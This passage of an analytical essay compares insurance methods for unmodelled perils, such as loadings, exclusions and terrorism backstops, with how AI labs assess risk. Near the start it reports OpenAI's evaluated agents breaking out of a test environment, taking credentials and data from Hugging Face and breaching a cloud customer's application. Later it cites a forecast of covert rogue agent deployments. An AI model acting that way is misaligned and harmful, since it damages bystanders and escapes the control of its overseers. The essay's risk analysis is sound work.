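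The agents obtained credentials and some private data from Hugging Face and broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but OpenAI staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

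In insurance terms, this was a secondary effect. OpenAI was testing its models partly to find out how much they could help an attacker, and the test itself harmed a third party. The nine cyberattack models would have estimated the loss at zero because each one starts with a number of human attackers, and Lloyd's test for wrong parameters would not have changed that estimate.

OpenAI's framework, dated April 2025, contained most of the elements of the break-in, but its tables of risks do not mention harm to an outside company during a test. It warned that models with hacking skill and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes, the isolated computers in which agents run, but the consequence it described was that OpenAI might lose its ability to track other risks. It also listed cyberattacks without human direction as a subject for research. OpenAI limited the framework to harms on the scale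 of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and the break-in was far smaller.

METR's assessment from the spring came closer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. So the mechanism was known, but the assessment left out the harm to bystanders, much as models of Japanese earthquakes covered the shaking and left out the tsunami. An assessor would also have had little reason to include that harm while OpenAI considered its test environment "highly isolated". OpenAI still used that phrase in its first disclosure, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*.

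Some critics think the framework already required more protection than OpenAI provided. OpenAI had argued, regarding an earlier model, that its safeguards against misalignment applied only when a model had both high hacking ability and long-range autonomy. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) observed that the agents in the July incident reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet that condition. If the critics are right, a better list of risks would not have been enough. On August 18, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, and began to rewrite the framework.

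### Self-improvement and gradual loss of influence

OpenAI measures how much a model can speed up AI research, but it has no measure of the harm that self-improving AI could cause. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 had not reached High.

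These thresholds concern the speed of research. Estimating a loss would also require the chance that people lose control at a given speed and the damage that would follow. A hurricane model with wind speeds but no vulnerability curves would be incomplete in the same way. The research organisation RAND has used war games to explore what governments might do after a loss of control, but Carpenter and colleagues note that such games do not produce systematic loss estimates.

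Gradual loss of human influence would occur if people handed one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer change course. There seems to be no quantitative estimate of this scenario, partly because it might never include an event that anyone could date and enter in a catalogue. It is also unclear what to measure. The share of decisions that AI makes would be a poor guide, since handing over a million spelling corrections matters less than handing over one military command.

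OpenAI's criteria would probably screen out a slow loss of influence. The company tracks a risk most closely only if it can measure the relevant ability and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of influence might eventually be impossible to remedy, but it would fail the measurement test. OpenAI keeps a second list for risks that need more research before anyone can measure them, but this scenario is not on it. The criteria make sense for deciding whether to release a particular AI model. However, they also make the company less likely to ever develop a measure for this scenario, just as insurers' neglect of secondary perils has helped to keep models of those perils weak.

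### The dispute over probabilities for loss of control

Supporters of numerical estimates say numbers make disagreements easier to resolve. If two people both call a risk "serious", they may not notice that one means ten times as much as the other. Murray and colleagues make this argument for cyberattacks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that developers estimate a wide range of AI risks on one absolute scale, using methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Its workbook combines the estimates into a report card. The card would help a company compare risks, but it could also put a figure based on years of attack records beside one based on a single assessor's guess.

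Carpenter and colleagues argue that even noisy estimates are worth collecting, noting that insuring against terrorism looked hopeless in autumn 2001 and is now an established business. This example is weaker support for estimating probabilities than it appears, because the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold, and the Treasury's exercise has insurers estimate only what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. The example does suggest that people can estimate the cost of a disaster whose probability they don't know. In one exercise, the estimated cost of an attack on nuclear power plants was more than $240 billion.

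Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that sceptics doubt anyone can price risks this complex and unforeseen with so little historical data. The cyberattack study partly supports that doubt. One of its experts gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently ignoring the baseline, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Cybersecurity experts can at least correct their mistakes by looking at thousands of real attacks, but nobody has seen a lasting loss of control over an advanced AI system.

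In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, judged that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. This figure describes how far AI behaviour has moved, not the probability of a takeover. Cotra also expects that leading agents will probably be able to set up a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months of late August 2026. Evaluators can test for this ability, so by March 2027 they should be able to say whether the forecast was roughly right. A record of such forecasts would give people some reason to trust or distrust the same forecaster on the larger question of takeover.

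Until such a record exists, the ranking of two risks can depend on a guessed probability, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a provider outage has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, for an average loss of $1 billion a year. Suppose also that loss of control would cost $100 trillion. If its yearly chance is one in a million, the average loss is $100 million a year and the outage ranks higher. If the chance is one in a thousand, the average is $100 billion and loss of control ranks far higher. Nobody has the evidence to choose between those two probabilities, so a ranking based on a single best guess would not be justified.

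The two risks are equal if the yearly chance is one in 100,000. A funder can ask experts whether they think the chance is higher or lower than that, and why, which is easier to answer than what the probability is. An expert who is unsure whether the chance is 0.1% or 5% can still give a usable answer, because both are well above one in 100,000. But this only addresses the size of the risk, and the funder also needs to know how much of it a given amount of work would remove.

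## Adding a charge for what the model omits

An insurer that knows its model omits a peril can raise its prices to make up for the gap. Actuaries, who calculate prices and reserves for insurers, usually treat a premium as the sum of three amounts:

premium = expected loss + charge for risk + expenses

The expected loss is the average yearly loss. The charge for risk pays investors for putting up capital that a bad year could wipe out. Expenses include staff, commissions and claims handling.

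An omitted peril can make both the expected loss and the charge for risk too low. Take the coastal insurer whose model left out river floods. Suppose it has $6 million of expenses, and its investors want 5% a year on capital equal to its 1-in-200 loss. In millions of dollars, its premiums would be:

| What the model includes | Expected loss | Charge for risk | Expenses | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
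| No river flood | 10.4 | 30 | 6 | 46.4 |
| A flood costing $800m, with a 0.4% yearly chance | 13.6 | 40 | 6 | 59.6 |
| A flood costing $5bn, with a 0.05% yearly chance | 12.9 | 30 | 6 | 48.9 |

Adding the $800 million flood raises the premium by $13.2 million, of which $3.2 million is expected loss. An insurer that added only the expected loss would charge $10 million too little. The $5 billion flood raises the premium by just $2.5 million, because it is too rare to change the 1-in-200 loss. This loading corrects the price, since it would pay for such floods on average over many thousands of years, but the insurer would still go bankrupt the first time one happened.

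The most detailed rules about these loadings concern reserves. European law mostly leaves prices to insurers, but regulators check technical provisions, the money insurers set aside for claims on policies they have already sold. The largest part is the best estimate, a probability-weighted average of all future payments, including those for events that have never happened to the insurer. The price of new policies should include the same expected cost, since an insurer that reserved for an event but didn't charge for it would be selling cover below cost.

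### Four ways to estimate the missing loss

The British guide to non-modelled risks describes four kinds of method: expert judgement, statistical methods, geospatial methods and extended use of an existing model. The river flood shows how they differ.

To use expert judgement, the insurer asks hydrologists, claims staff and underwriters how often the river might flood the city and how much a flood would cost. This works even without records, but the answer depends heavily on whom the insurer asks. To make a statistical estimate, the insurer adjusts past flood losses for inflation and new building, then fits a curve that extends beyond the largest loss. If the river has flooded only twice, many different curves will fit those losses.

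To make a geospatial estimate, the insurer maps the area that a flood would cover and adds up the insured value inside it. If the total is $2 billion and water would destroy 40% of it, the loss is $800 million. The map doesn't show how often this would happen, so the insurer might combine that loss with the hydrologists' estimate of a 0.4% chance per year.

An insurer could extend an existing model by running a flood model built for a similar river abroad, or by adding a percentage to modelled hurricane losses to account for flooding. The percentage is quick to apply, but it makes flood losses rise and fall with hurricane losses, so it puts flooding in the wrong years if the river usually floods after ordinary rain.

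### Deriving a loading from the shape of the losses

All of these methods work best when someone has named the peril. For events that nobody has named, many actuaries use a formula that requires no description of the event. Lloyd's considered using history as a guide and estimating the cost of a range of current threats before proposing the formula approach in its guidance on technical provisions. In *ENID Loading* (Kirk and Krvavych, 2016), Kirk, who worked on the guidance, remembers thinking in 2009 that "surely it can't be a big number" and that the method had to be simple and easy to explain. The first indicative loadings were 3–5%.

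Insurers add this charge because their data include ordinary outcomes but not the worst ones, so the average they calculate is too low. Lloyd's defined the correction as the true average divided by the average of the "realistically foreseeable" outcomes. It did not give a formula, but *Binary Events Loading for Solvency II Technical Provisions* (Krvavych, 2015) derives one from first principles.

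Suppose the total that the insurer will eventually pay, X, follows a lognormal distribution. This means that the logarithm of X follows a bell curve, here with mean μ and standard deviation s. The true average is

E[X] = exp(μ + s²/2)

Now suppose the data contain only outcomes up to percentile p. Let z_p be the point on the standard bell curve with probability p below it. The largest outcome in the data is then b = exp(μ + s·z_p), and the average of the outcomes up to b is

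E[X | X ≤ b] = (1/p) × ∫ exp(μ + s·u) φ(u) du, with u running from −∞ to z_p

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Multiplying that curve by exp(s·u) shifts it to the right by s and scales it up by exp(s²/2). The integral therefore equals exp(μ + s²/2) × Φ(z_p − s), where Φ gives the area under the curve to the left of a point. Substituting the true average gives

E[X | X ≤ b] = E[X] × Φ(z_p − s) / p

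and so

uplift = true average / observed average = p / Φ(z_p − s)

The loading is the uplift minus one. It grows quickly as losses become more variable or the data less complete:

| Worst outcome in the data | Loading if s = 0.5 | Loading if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1-in-20 (p = 0.95) | 8.7% | 28% |
| 1-in-100 (p = 0.99) | 2.5% | 9.1% |
| 1-in-200 (p = 0.995) | 1.4% | 5.6% |

In the top right-hand case, Φ(z_p − s) is 0.74, so the worst 5% of outcomes account for 26% of the expected cost. If the true average is $10 million, the average in the insurer's data will be $7.8 million, and adding 28% brings it back to $10 million.

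### What the data cannot check

An insurer can write the same uplift without assuming any distribution. If R is the average outcome above the cut-off divided by the average outcome below it, then

uplift = p + (1 − p) × R

In the example, the worst 5% of outcomes average about $52 million, so R is about 6.7 and the uplift is again 28%. But the insurer has no data above the cut-off, so it gets R entirely by assuming that the lognormal curve continues there. If the worst 5% of outcomes instead averaged $150 million, the insurer's data would be the same, but the correct loading would be 91%.

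Krvavych's criticism partly concerns a more practical problem. The insurer doesn't know s either, and can calculate only the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of the outcomes it has seen. Actuaries had been using two approximations that convert this figure into s as though the data were complete. One then applies the formula above. The other does the same but replaces the p in the numerator with 1, on the grounds that p is close to 1.

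For an observed variation of 30% and data up to the 1-in-20 outcome, the exact loading is 5.2%, while the finer approximation gives 4.2% and the cruder one 9.7%. The cruder approximation would add 5.3% to a payment that never varied, which cannot be right. Kirk and Krvavych calculate that the cruder approximation overstates the loading by 65% to 350% for reserves with variation between 10% and 35%.

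The finer approximation errs in the other direction because removing the worst outcomes also makes the remaining ones look less variable. In this example, an observed variation of 30% corresponds to a true variation of about 36%. The error is small for steady business such as motor insurance, where Krvavych puts variation at 10–12% excluding injury claims, and larger for liability insurance, where variation can reach 50%. These figures all describe reserves, though. A lognormal with s = 1 has a variation of 131%, well beyond the range Krvavych tabulates, and yearly catastrophe losses can vary even more.

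Krvavych also proposes a method he calls distribution-free, for reserves whose distribution is more or less skewed (stretched towards large losses) than a lognormal. It requires the observed variation, the cut-off p, and the skewness divided by the variation. This ratio is 2 for a gamma distribution, slightly over 3 for a lognormal and more than 4 for an inverse-gamma.

The method rescales the reserve to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then approximates the result as a₁Z + a₂(Z² − 1), where Z follows the standard bell curve. The skewness determines the two coefficients. A computer searches for the true variation that would produce the observed variation if the worst outcomes were removed, and the loading is calculated from that true variation. For a reserve with an observed variation of 30%, a ratio of 4 and data up to the 1-in-20 outcome, the loading is 5.2%. Krvavych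 corrects this to 5.7% by interpolating between the exact results for the lognormal and inverse-gamma distributions.

This method is more flexible than the lognormal formula, but "distribution-free" is too strong a name because the method assumes that a single number controls the distribution's shape, and the correction relies on named distributions. It also takes the skewness ratio from the observed data, which is a serious weakness because the missing outcomes cause most of the skewness. For the lognormal reserve with an observed variation of 30%, the true ratio is 3.1, but the outcomes below the cut-off have a ratio of about 1.2. An actuary who trusted the data would conclude that the reserve was less skewed than a gamma distribution and choose too low a loading.

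Krvavych's exact loadings depend on the choice of distribution. For the same observed variation and cut-off, they are 4.6% for a gamma, 5.2% for a lognormal and 6.1% for an inverse-gamma. On a reserve of $100 million, the highest and lowest differ by $1.5 million, which most insurers could tolerate. But this comparison covers only smooth curves from a few standard families, so it provides no evidence about what happens if the omitted losses come from a peril with its own distribution.

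The cut-off is also a guess. An insurer with 20 years of data might set p at 0.95, but there is a 36% chance that 20 years contain no 1-in-20 year, and an 18% chance that they contain a 1-in-100 year. Kirk and Krvavych suggest choosing the cut-off by combining scenarios with expert judgement. They also work backwards from an insurer's loading to the worst outcome it can foresee. For a lognormal reserve with a typical variation of 15%, a 3% loading implies that the insurer can foresee nothing worse than a 1-in-12 outcome, and a 5% loading implies nothing worse than 1-in-8. If the insurer could foresee a 1-in-200 outcome, as many insurers assume in their capital models, its loading should be below 0.75%.

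Kirk and Krvavych still conclude that the original 3–5% was sensible. That range is reasonable for some liability business, since the exact loading with data up to the 1-in-20 outcome is 3.1% at a variation of 20% and 5.2% at 30%, but it looks too high for motor insurance. An insurer that picks 3% because others use it, then works backwards to a p that produces 3%, learns nothing about what its data omit.

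For an unmodelled peril, the formula fails as Lloyd's 25% test does, because a percentage of zero is zero. The method can extend a known distribution to include worse outcomes of the same kind, but it cannot add events that are missing from the event loss table.

### What regulators and Lloyd's require

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British insurers, stated in *Solvency II* (2014) that insurers must allow for events not in their data when they calculate technical provisions, and that "applying a simple percentage uplift without justification is not an adequate method". Some of the seven responses to its consultation called parts of the proposals overly burdensome. The PRA replied that it would apply them proportionately and would not prescribe a method. The updated text (PRA, 2024) keeps the sentence about uplifts word for word.

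The rule still allows an actuary to add a percentage, such as 5%, after explaining the choice of cut-off and distribution, even though the data cannot confirm either. The required explanation gives a supervisor something specific to disagree with. For example, the supervisor could point out that the insurer claims to foresee a 1-in-200 outcome elsewhere in its accounts.

The PRA avoids the older names "binary events" and "extreme events" because an event missing from the data need not be rare or extreme. This is a problem for the truncated-distribution formula, which assumes that only the worst outcomes are missing. If no medium-sized flood happened to occur in the past 20 years, the data would have a gap below the cut-off, where the formula assumes they are complete. Insurers can also create gaps by deleting an unusually large claim so that it won't distort the average. The PRA expects them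 to add back an allowance unless they have shown that nothing similar could happen again.

Similar expectations apply to the models insurers use to calculate capital. An insurer that licenses an earthquake model should make sure its own model also covers tsunamis. It cannot defend an assumption merely by calling it industry standard, so copying a competitor's loading would also be a poor defence.

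Lloyd's guidance for 2026 also rejects implicit allowances, because nobody can validate them. Suppose an actuary rounds up the hurricane loss estimate and treats the excess as an allowance for floods. The total may be adequate, but no one can tell how much of it is for floods, and a colleague who later corrects the hurricane figure will unknowingly remove the flood allowance.

An insurer should estimate the charge even when data are poor. Lloyd's *Non-Natural Catastrophe Exposure Management* (2024) reviews how syndicates handle disasters such as pandemics, wars and cyberattacks, for which records are short and models incomplete. Under best practice, a syndicate with missing data makes assumptions, writes them down and justifies them. Before the year-end 2024 reserving exercise, Lloyd's also warned syndicates' chief actuaries that traditional methods alone might be inadequate for events without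 precedent in its data.

Most of these numbers come from expert judgement, so Lloyd's looks closely at how syndicates manage it. It expects them to document each judgement consistently, justify it clearly, have experts with different backgrounds challenge it, and test how much the result changes if it is wrong. After a real event, the better syndicates also compare their assumptions with the claims and revise them. For a flood, that might mean recording who chose the 0.4% yearly chance and why, recalculating the premium at 0.2% and 0.8%, and reviewing the figure after the next flood on a similar river.

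These precautions are sensible, but the review describes good procedures without measuring whether they produce better estimates. It notes that most syndicates use disaster scenarios either to build their loss curves or to test them. If a syndicate used the same few scenarios for both, its curves would almost certainly pass the test.

### Why insurers charge more when experts disagree

An insurer may also charge extra because it distrusts a probability estimate. In surveys reported in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993), actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers all wanted higher premiums when a probability was ambiguous, meaning that experts were unsure of it or disagreed about it.

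The survey of underwriters, which Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues describe further in *Ambiguity and Underwriter Decision Processes* (1995), went to 190 randomly chosen insurance companies. Underwriters at 43 of them returned 171 of the 896 questionnaires. Some priced an earthquake risk in versions ranging from the clearest, where experts agreed on both the probability and the size of the loss, to the vaguest, where both were uncertain. They wanted between 1.43 and 1.77 times as much for the vaguest version as for the clearest, so an underwriter who would have charged $10,000 for the clearest would have charged roughly $14,000 to $18,000 for the vaguest. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because fewer than a fifth of the questionnaires came back, each ratio comes from a small group, and nobody was risking real money.

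Whether this is prudence or bias depends partly on which component of the premium the extra money belongs to. Suppose half the experts put the yearly chance of a $1 million loss at 0.1% and the other half at 1.9%. If both groups are equally credible, the average is 1% and the expected loss is $10,000. An insurer with a single such policy faces the same risk as if all the experts had agreed on 1%.

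Disagreement among experts about the chance of a claim matters a great deal when an insurer sells 1,000 similar policies. If the chance is known to be 1% per policy and the losses are independent, the insurer expects 10 claims a year, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the experts disagree, the expected number is either about one or about 19, depending on who is right, and the standard deviation rises to between 9 and 10. Selling more policies doesn't help, because the same mistake affects all of them. The insurer therefore needs more capital, and a higher charge for risk is reasonable.

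But the questionnaire asked for the pure premium, which normally means the expected loss alone, and this makes a surcharge harder to justify. One defence is that customers tend to buy from whichever insurer most underestimates an uncertain risk, so a careful insurer adds something to its own estimate. Another is that an underwriter may take disagreement among experts as a sign that they have all missed something. Both are plausible, but neither obviously justifies a surcharge of 43% or 77%.

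Some of the extra charge is therefore prudent, and some is probably bias. An insurer may also count the same doubt several times. An underwriter may raise the expected loss by half out of caution, an actuary may add a loading for events not in data, and the finance department may then demand more capital because the risk is uncertain. The customer pays for all three or goes without cover. Writing down the reason for each amount, as the British rules require for reserves, would at least show where the amounts overlap.

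### Holding back safety effort for unlisted scenarios

A laboratory or funder could make a similar allowance by reserving a share of its safety effort for AI failure scenarios that are not on its list. The rules for insurers suggest stating that share explicitly and justifying its size. Keeping 10% for unknown risks without a reason for choosing that figure would be a flat uplift. Relying on general research to protect against surprises would be an implicit allowance, which could shrink to nothing before a product launch without anyone noticing.

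The share devoted to surprises is probably small. In the count by Yu and colleagues, only about 1% of safety benchmarks were designed to find unforeseen behaviour. That may not be too low, since it is hard to write a test for something nobody has thought of. But the figure results from many separate decisions by benchmark designers, and there is no sign that anyone chose it. The designers also seem to give vague risks less weight, whereas the underwriters gave them more.

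A laboratory could begin to justify a share by listing the scenarios it is preparing for each January, then counting the serious incidents that matched none of them each December. For OpenAI, the Hugging Face break-in would have counted as a miss. If three of 20 incidents were misses, 15% would be a defensible starting share.

The count would be a weak measure because it treats a leaked password and a stolen model as equal, and because a laboratory could improve its record by writing vaguer scenarios that match almost anything. The incident data are also truncated, like an insurer's claims, because no AI disaster on the scale that worries people most has happened yet. The laboratory would not know R, the ratio between the worst outcomes and the ordinary ones, and would have even less basis than an insurer for assuming a curve.

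Insurance also has an advantage over safety work because money can cover any kind of loss. A dollar collected for wildfire can pay a dollar of flood claims, so the insurer doesn't need to know which peril it has overlooked. A researcher who has spent five years on biological weapons cannot immediately investigate a swarm of software agents, and computing power is no use to a team with no experiment to run. Most safety work also has to be done before the harm occurs, when nobody knows what form it will take.

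A reserve can avoid this problem if it is spent on things that could help in many kinds of emergency, such as investigators, spare computing power and arrangements for shutting systems down. More investigators might have shortened the three weeks between the first warning at OpenAI and the discovery that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. But they might also have let the evaluation continue, as the staff who saw the warning did, so the reserve would also have needed someone with the authority to stop it.

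The reserve could also pay people to look for missing scenarios, through studies of near misses or outside access to internal models. A search would succeed if it added a scenario to the main list, where it could be prioritized like any other. Each year, the funder could check how many scenarios the reserve had added and whether any had changed a decision.

Funding decisions are hard when nobody can say what work on a scenario would achieve. Suppose a funder believes that gradual loss of human influence is a serious danger and sets aside $10 million for it. If no one can name a project that would make it less likely, the size of the danger is no reason to spend the money now. The funder could pay for small exploratory projects and keep the rest, but it would struggle to interpret the results. Several years without a useful idea might mean that the problem is intractable, that the funder chose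 the wrong people, or that the next project would have found something. An insurer, by contrast, eventually learns from its claims whether a loading was too small.

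## Excluding a peril and what happens to the risk

An insurer that cannot settle on a loading can refuse to cover the peril by adding an exclusion, a policy clause stating that the insurer will not pay for losses from a named cause. It can instead keep the cover but set a sublimit, which is a lower maximum payment for that cause than for others. It can also cap its total payment for one event, however many customers claim.

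Suppose the $800 million river flood damages 4,000 buildings that the coastal insurer covers, at a cost of $200,000 each.

| Policy terms for flood | Insurer pays | Owners bear |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $800m | $0 |
| Sublimit of $50,000 per building | $200m | $600m |
| Cap of $100m on all flood claims from one event | $100m | $700m |
| Exclusion | $0 | $800m |

Every row adds up to $800 million, because the wording of a policy has no effect on the river.

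An exclusion also makes the insurer's catastrophe model correct without any change to the software. The model shows no flood losses, and once the policies exclude floods, the insurer has none. Its average yearly loss is then $10.4 million and its 1-in-200 loss is $600 million, as modelled. But the exclusion has to hold up in a dispute. A hurricane can bring wind and floodwater on the same night, and if the policy covers only wind, someone has to establish which one destroyed the house.

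### Why insurers stop quoting a price

Insurers are most likely to exclude a peril that would strike many policies at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $10 million a year whether or not the claims are related. If they are independent, claims in a 1-in-200 year total about $19 million. If one event triggers all of them, they total $1 billion. Investors who want a 5% annual return on the capital needed to cover such a year would require about $1 million in the first case and $50 million in the second. Before expenses, the premium rises from about $11,000 per policy to $60,000. Few customers would pay $60,000 a year to avoid an average loss of $10,000 a year, so the insurer has little reason to offer the cover.

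In that example the insurer at least knows the worst case, because the policy limits add up to $1 billion. Some insurance, such as American workers' compensation, has no limit, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (US Treasury, Federal Insurance Office, 2026). Silent cover causes a similar problem, because an insurer that doesn't know which of its policies would have to pay can't add up their limits.

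Insurers may also be unable to defend any price for a peril. Underwriters asked about an ambiguous earthquake risk still named a price, though a higher one. But in October 2001, insurers and reinsurers said they did not know how much to charge for terrorism cover, according to GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2001).

### Terrorism after 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American commercial policies normally covered terrorism at no extra charge. Some mentioned it, and others covered it because they did not exclude it (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). The Federal Insurance Office puts the insured loss from the attacks at about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Reinsurers paid roughly two-thirds of it and were the first to withdraw. Insurers warned that terrorism reinsurance would be unavailable from 1 January 2002,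 and that without federal help they would then stop covering terrorism as commercial policies came up for renewal (Woodall, 2002, *Terrorism Insurance*).

Insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism, and most states had agreed by early 2002. In *Terrorism Insurance*, Hillman (2002) told a House subcommittee that February that insurers and reinsurers had concluded that terrorism was not an insurable risk at that time. The exclusions left the risk with building owners and the banks that lent to them, and some feared that lending and construction would stall.

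The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in late 2002, requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with most commercial property and liability policies, and in return the government pays part of their losses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) describes the current terms. The government pays only if the Treasury certifies the attack, which must have caused at least $5 million in insured losses, and the year's total exceeds $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums in the relevant lines, up from 7% in 2003 according to GAO. The government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $500 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $300 million, or $260 million in total, and the Treasury would pay $240 million.

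The government charges nothing for this in advance. It recovers some or all of the money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies, so a bakery in Nebraska might help cover losses from an attack on Chicago. Under the 2025 figures, if an attack caused $30 billion of insured losses and the Treasury paid $10 billion, it would have to collect 140% of its payment, or $14 billion. Government and insurers together owe no more than $100 billion for attacks in any one year, so policyholders would bear any losses above that.

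Congress meant the backstop to last three years while insurers developed a private alternative. It has extended the act four times, and the current version expires on 31 December 2027. The House passed a seven-year extension in June 2026 by 373 votes to 15, and the Senate passed one unanimously in September. The House bill, unlike the Senate's, would also raise the certification threshold to $10 million starting in 2029. On 7 December, Newsroom America listed another House vote on terrorism insurance for that week.

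The Treasury has never certified an attack, and it estimates that insurers collected $73.2 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025. The lack of certified attacks is weak evidence about whether insurers panicked in 2001, because an attack with a 1% yearly chance would have a 79% chance of not happening in 24 years. Markus Gesmann, a co-founder of a reinsurance research firm, spoke about insurers' behavior after disasters at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). He said that the perceived risk after a disaster is often much higher than the risk that insurers themselves see, which lets them charge more. Many insurers withdrew after the 2001 attacks, but others expected to make a great deal of money if they could tolerate the risk.

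Private reinsurance did return. The Treasury estimated the available terrorism reinsurance at $4–6 billion in 2005; in 2023, insurers reported having bought $76.6 billion of it for a single loss. The two figures measure slightly different things, and reinsurers say their participation depends on the backstop. The Congressional Research Service sees little success in finding a private replacement for it. Twenty-four years after Congress acted, insurers still widely exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological losses, which the act allows if the policy also excludes such losses from other causes. Building owners are therefore least likely to have cover for the most destructive attacks.

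### Pandemics, malware and silent wording

At the same workshop, the author Michele Wucker said that reinsurers had studied pandemic insurance exhaustively a few years before COVID-19 but that none had offered it. Her account is second-hand, and a little pandemic cover did exist. Wimbledon's organisers had bought some and claimed on it when they cancelled the 2020 tournament. Other insurers found that they had been selling pandemic cover unintentionally.

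Many British small businesses had policies that paid for lost income if a serious infectious disease broke out within a set distance of their premises, often 25 miles. These policies did not address a national epidemic. When the government closed pubs and shops in March 2020, insurers argued that it would have done so even without the cases near any particular business, so the local cases had not caused the loss. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, brought a test case on 21 sample wordings from eight insurers. It estimated the result could affect some 700 types of policy and 370,000 policyholders. In January 2021 the UK Supreme Court largely sided with the policyholders, reasoning that every case in the country had contributed to the closures.

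American insurers mostly won the lawsuits over COVID-19 business interruption claims, because their policies usually required physical damage to property. Many policies also contained a virus exclusion that the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms, had written in 2006 after the SARS outbreak. From 2020, insurers and reinsurers in other markets added disease exclusions, and the Lloyd's Market Association published model exclusion clauses.

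Property insurers had already learned the same lesson from cyber losses. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drugmaker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and a New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, almost six years after the attack.

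Lloyd's responded with a series of market bulletins, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends as a model for AI. From January 2020, starting with property insurance, every policy had to state whether it covered cyber losses. Syndicates could comply by either covering or excluding them. In 2022 Lloyd's also required specialised cyber policies starting from 31 March 2023 to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. Ordinary hacking stayed insurable, while the exclusion removed the part of the risk most likely to hit thousands of customers at once. Applying the exclusion requires working out which government was responsible, and the Merck case suggests that such disputes can be slow.

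### AI exclusions in 2026

Most American business policies predate the wide use of generative AI and do not mention it, so people generally assume it is covered. But ISO's exclusion for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026, and any American insurer that uses ISO's forms can adopt it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year. Citing the technology publication The Information, it also reports that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage.

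That figure is a share of requests, so it is a poor guide to how many policies now contain an exclusion. AIG, for example, filed for one but said it had no current plans to use it. The clauses also vary in breadth. One from W. R. Berkley applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's accusation might be enough to void the cover. Other insurers prefer sublimits. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Policies written for human intruders may already fail to cover such a break-in. For example, if a cyber policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor, that definition may not include a rogue agent.

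The insurers' reasons resemble those of 2001. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford for one provider's mistake to turn into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Individual losses are also hard to price because they vary too widely for an average to help an underwriter. CSIS contrasts the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

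Two attempts to map how much AI risk insurers have excluded give very different answers. A grid from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, pairs 14 AI risks with eight standard types of corporate insurance. According to CSIS, it marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, nine as limited and 13 as available. Leung and colleagues paired 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, 52.7% were covered, 27.5% were silent and 19.7% were excluded.

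Much of the difference comes from the choice of products. Leung and colleagues studied 26 items, of which 14 were products or endorsements offering AI cover, and the Geneva grid of standard policies largely leaves these out. Their percentages also give every product equal weight. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist start-up, accounts for 44 of the covered combinations, while the ISO exclusion, available to insurers across the country, accounts for only three of the excluded ones. The coders worked from insurers' public statements and seldom saw a contract. If an insurer's web page mentioned hallucination, they counted it as covered, and they describe the resulting share as an upper bound. The Geneva grid is probably the better guide for a business with only ordinary policies.

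Neither map shows which AI harms are common. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent kind of recent incident. Drift may be underreported, since a slowly worsening forecast rarely makes the news. But it is also easy to measure, and Munich Re's policy pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Insurers may prefer measurable risks, as the designers of safety benchmarks do.

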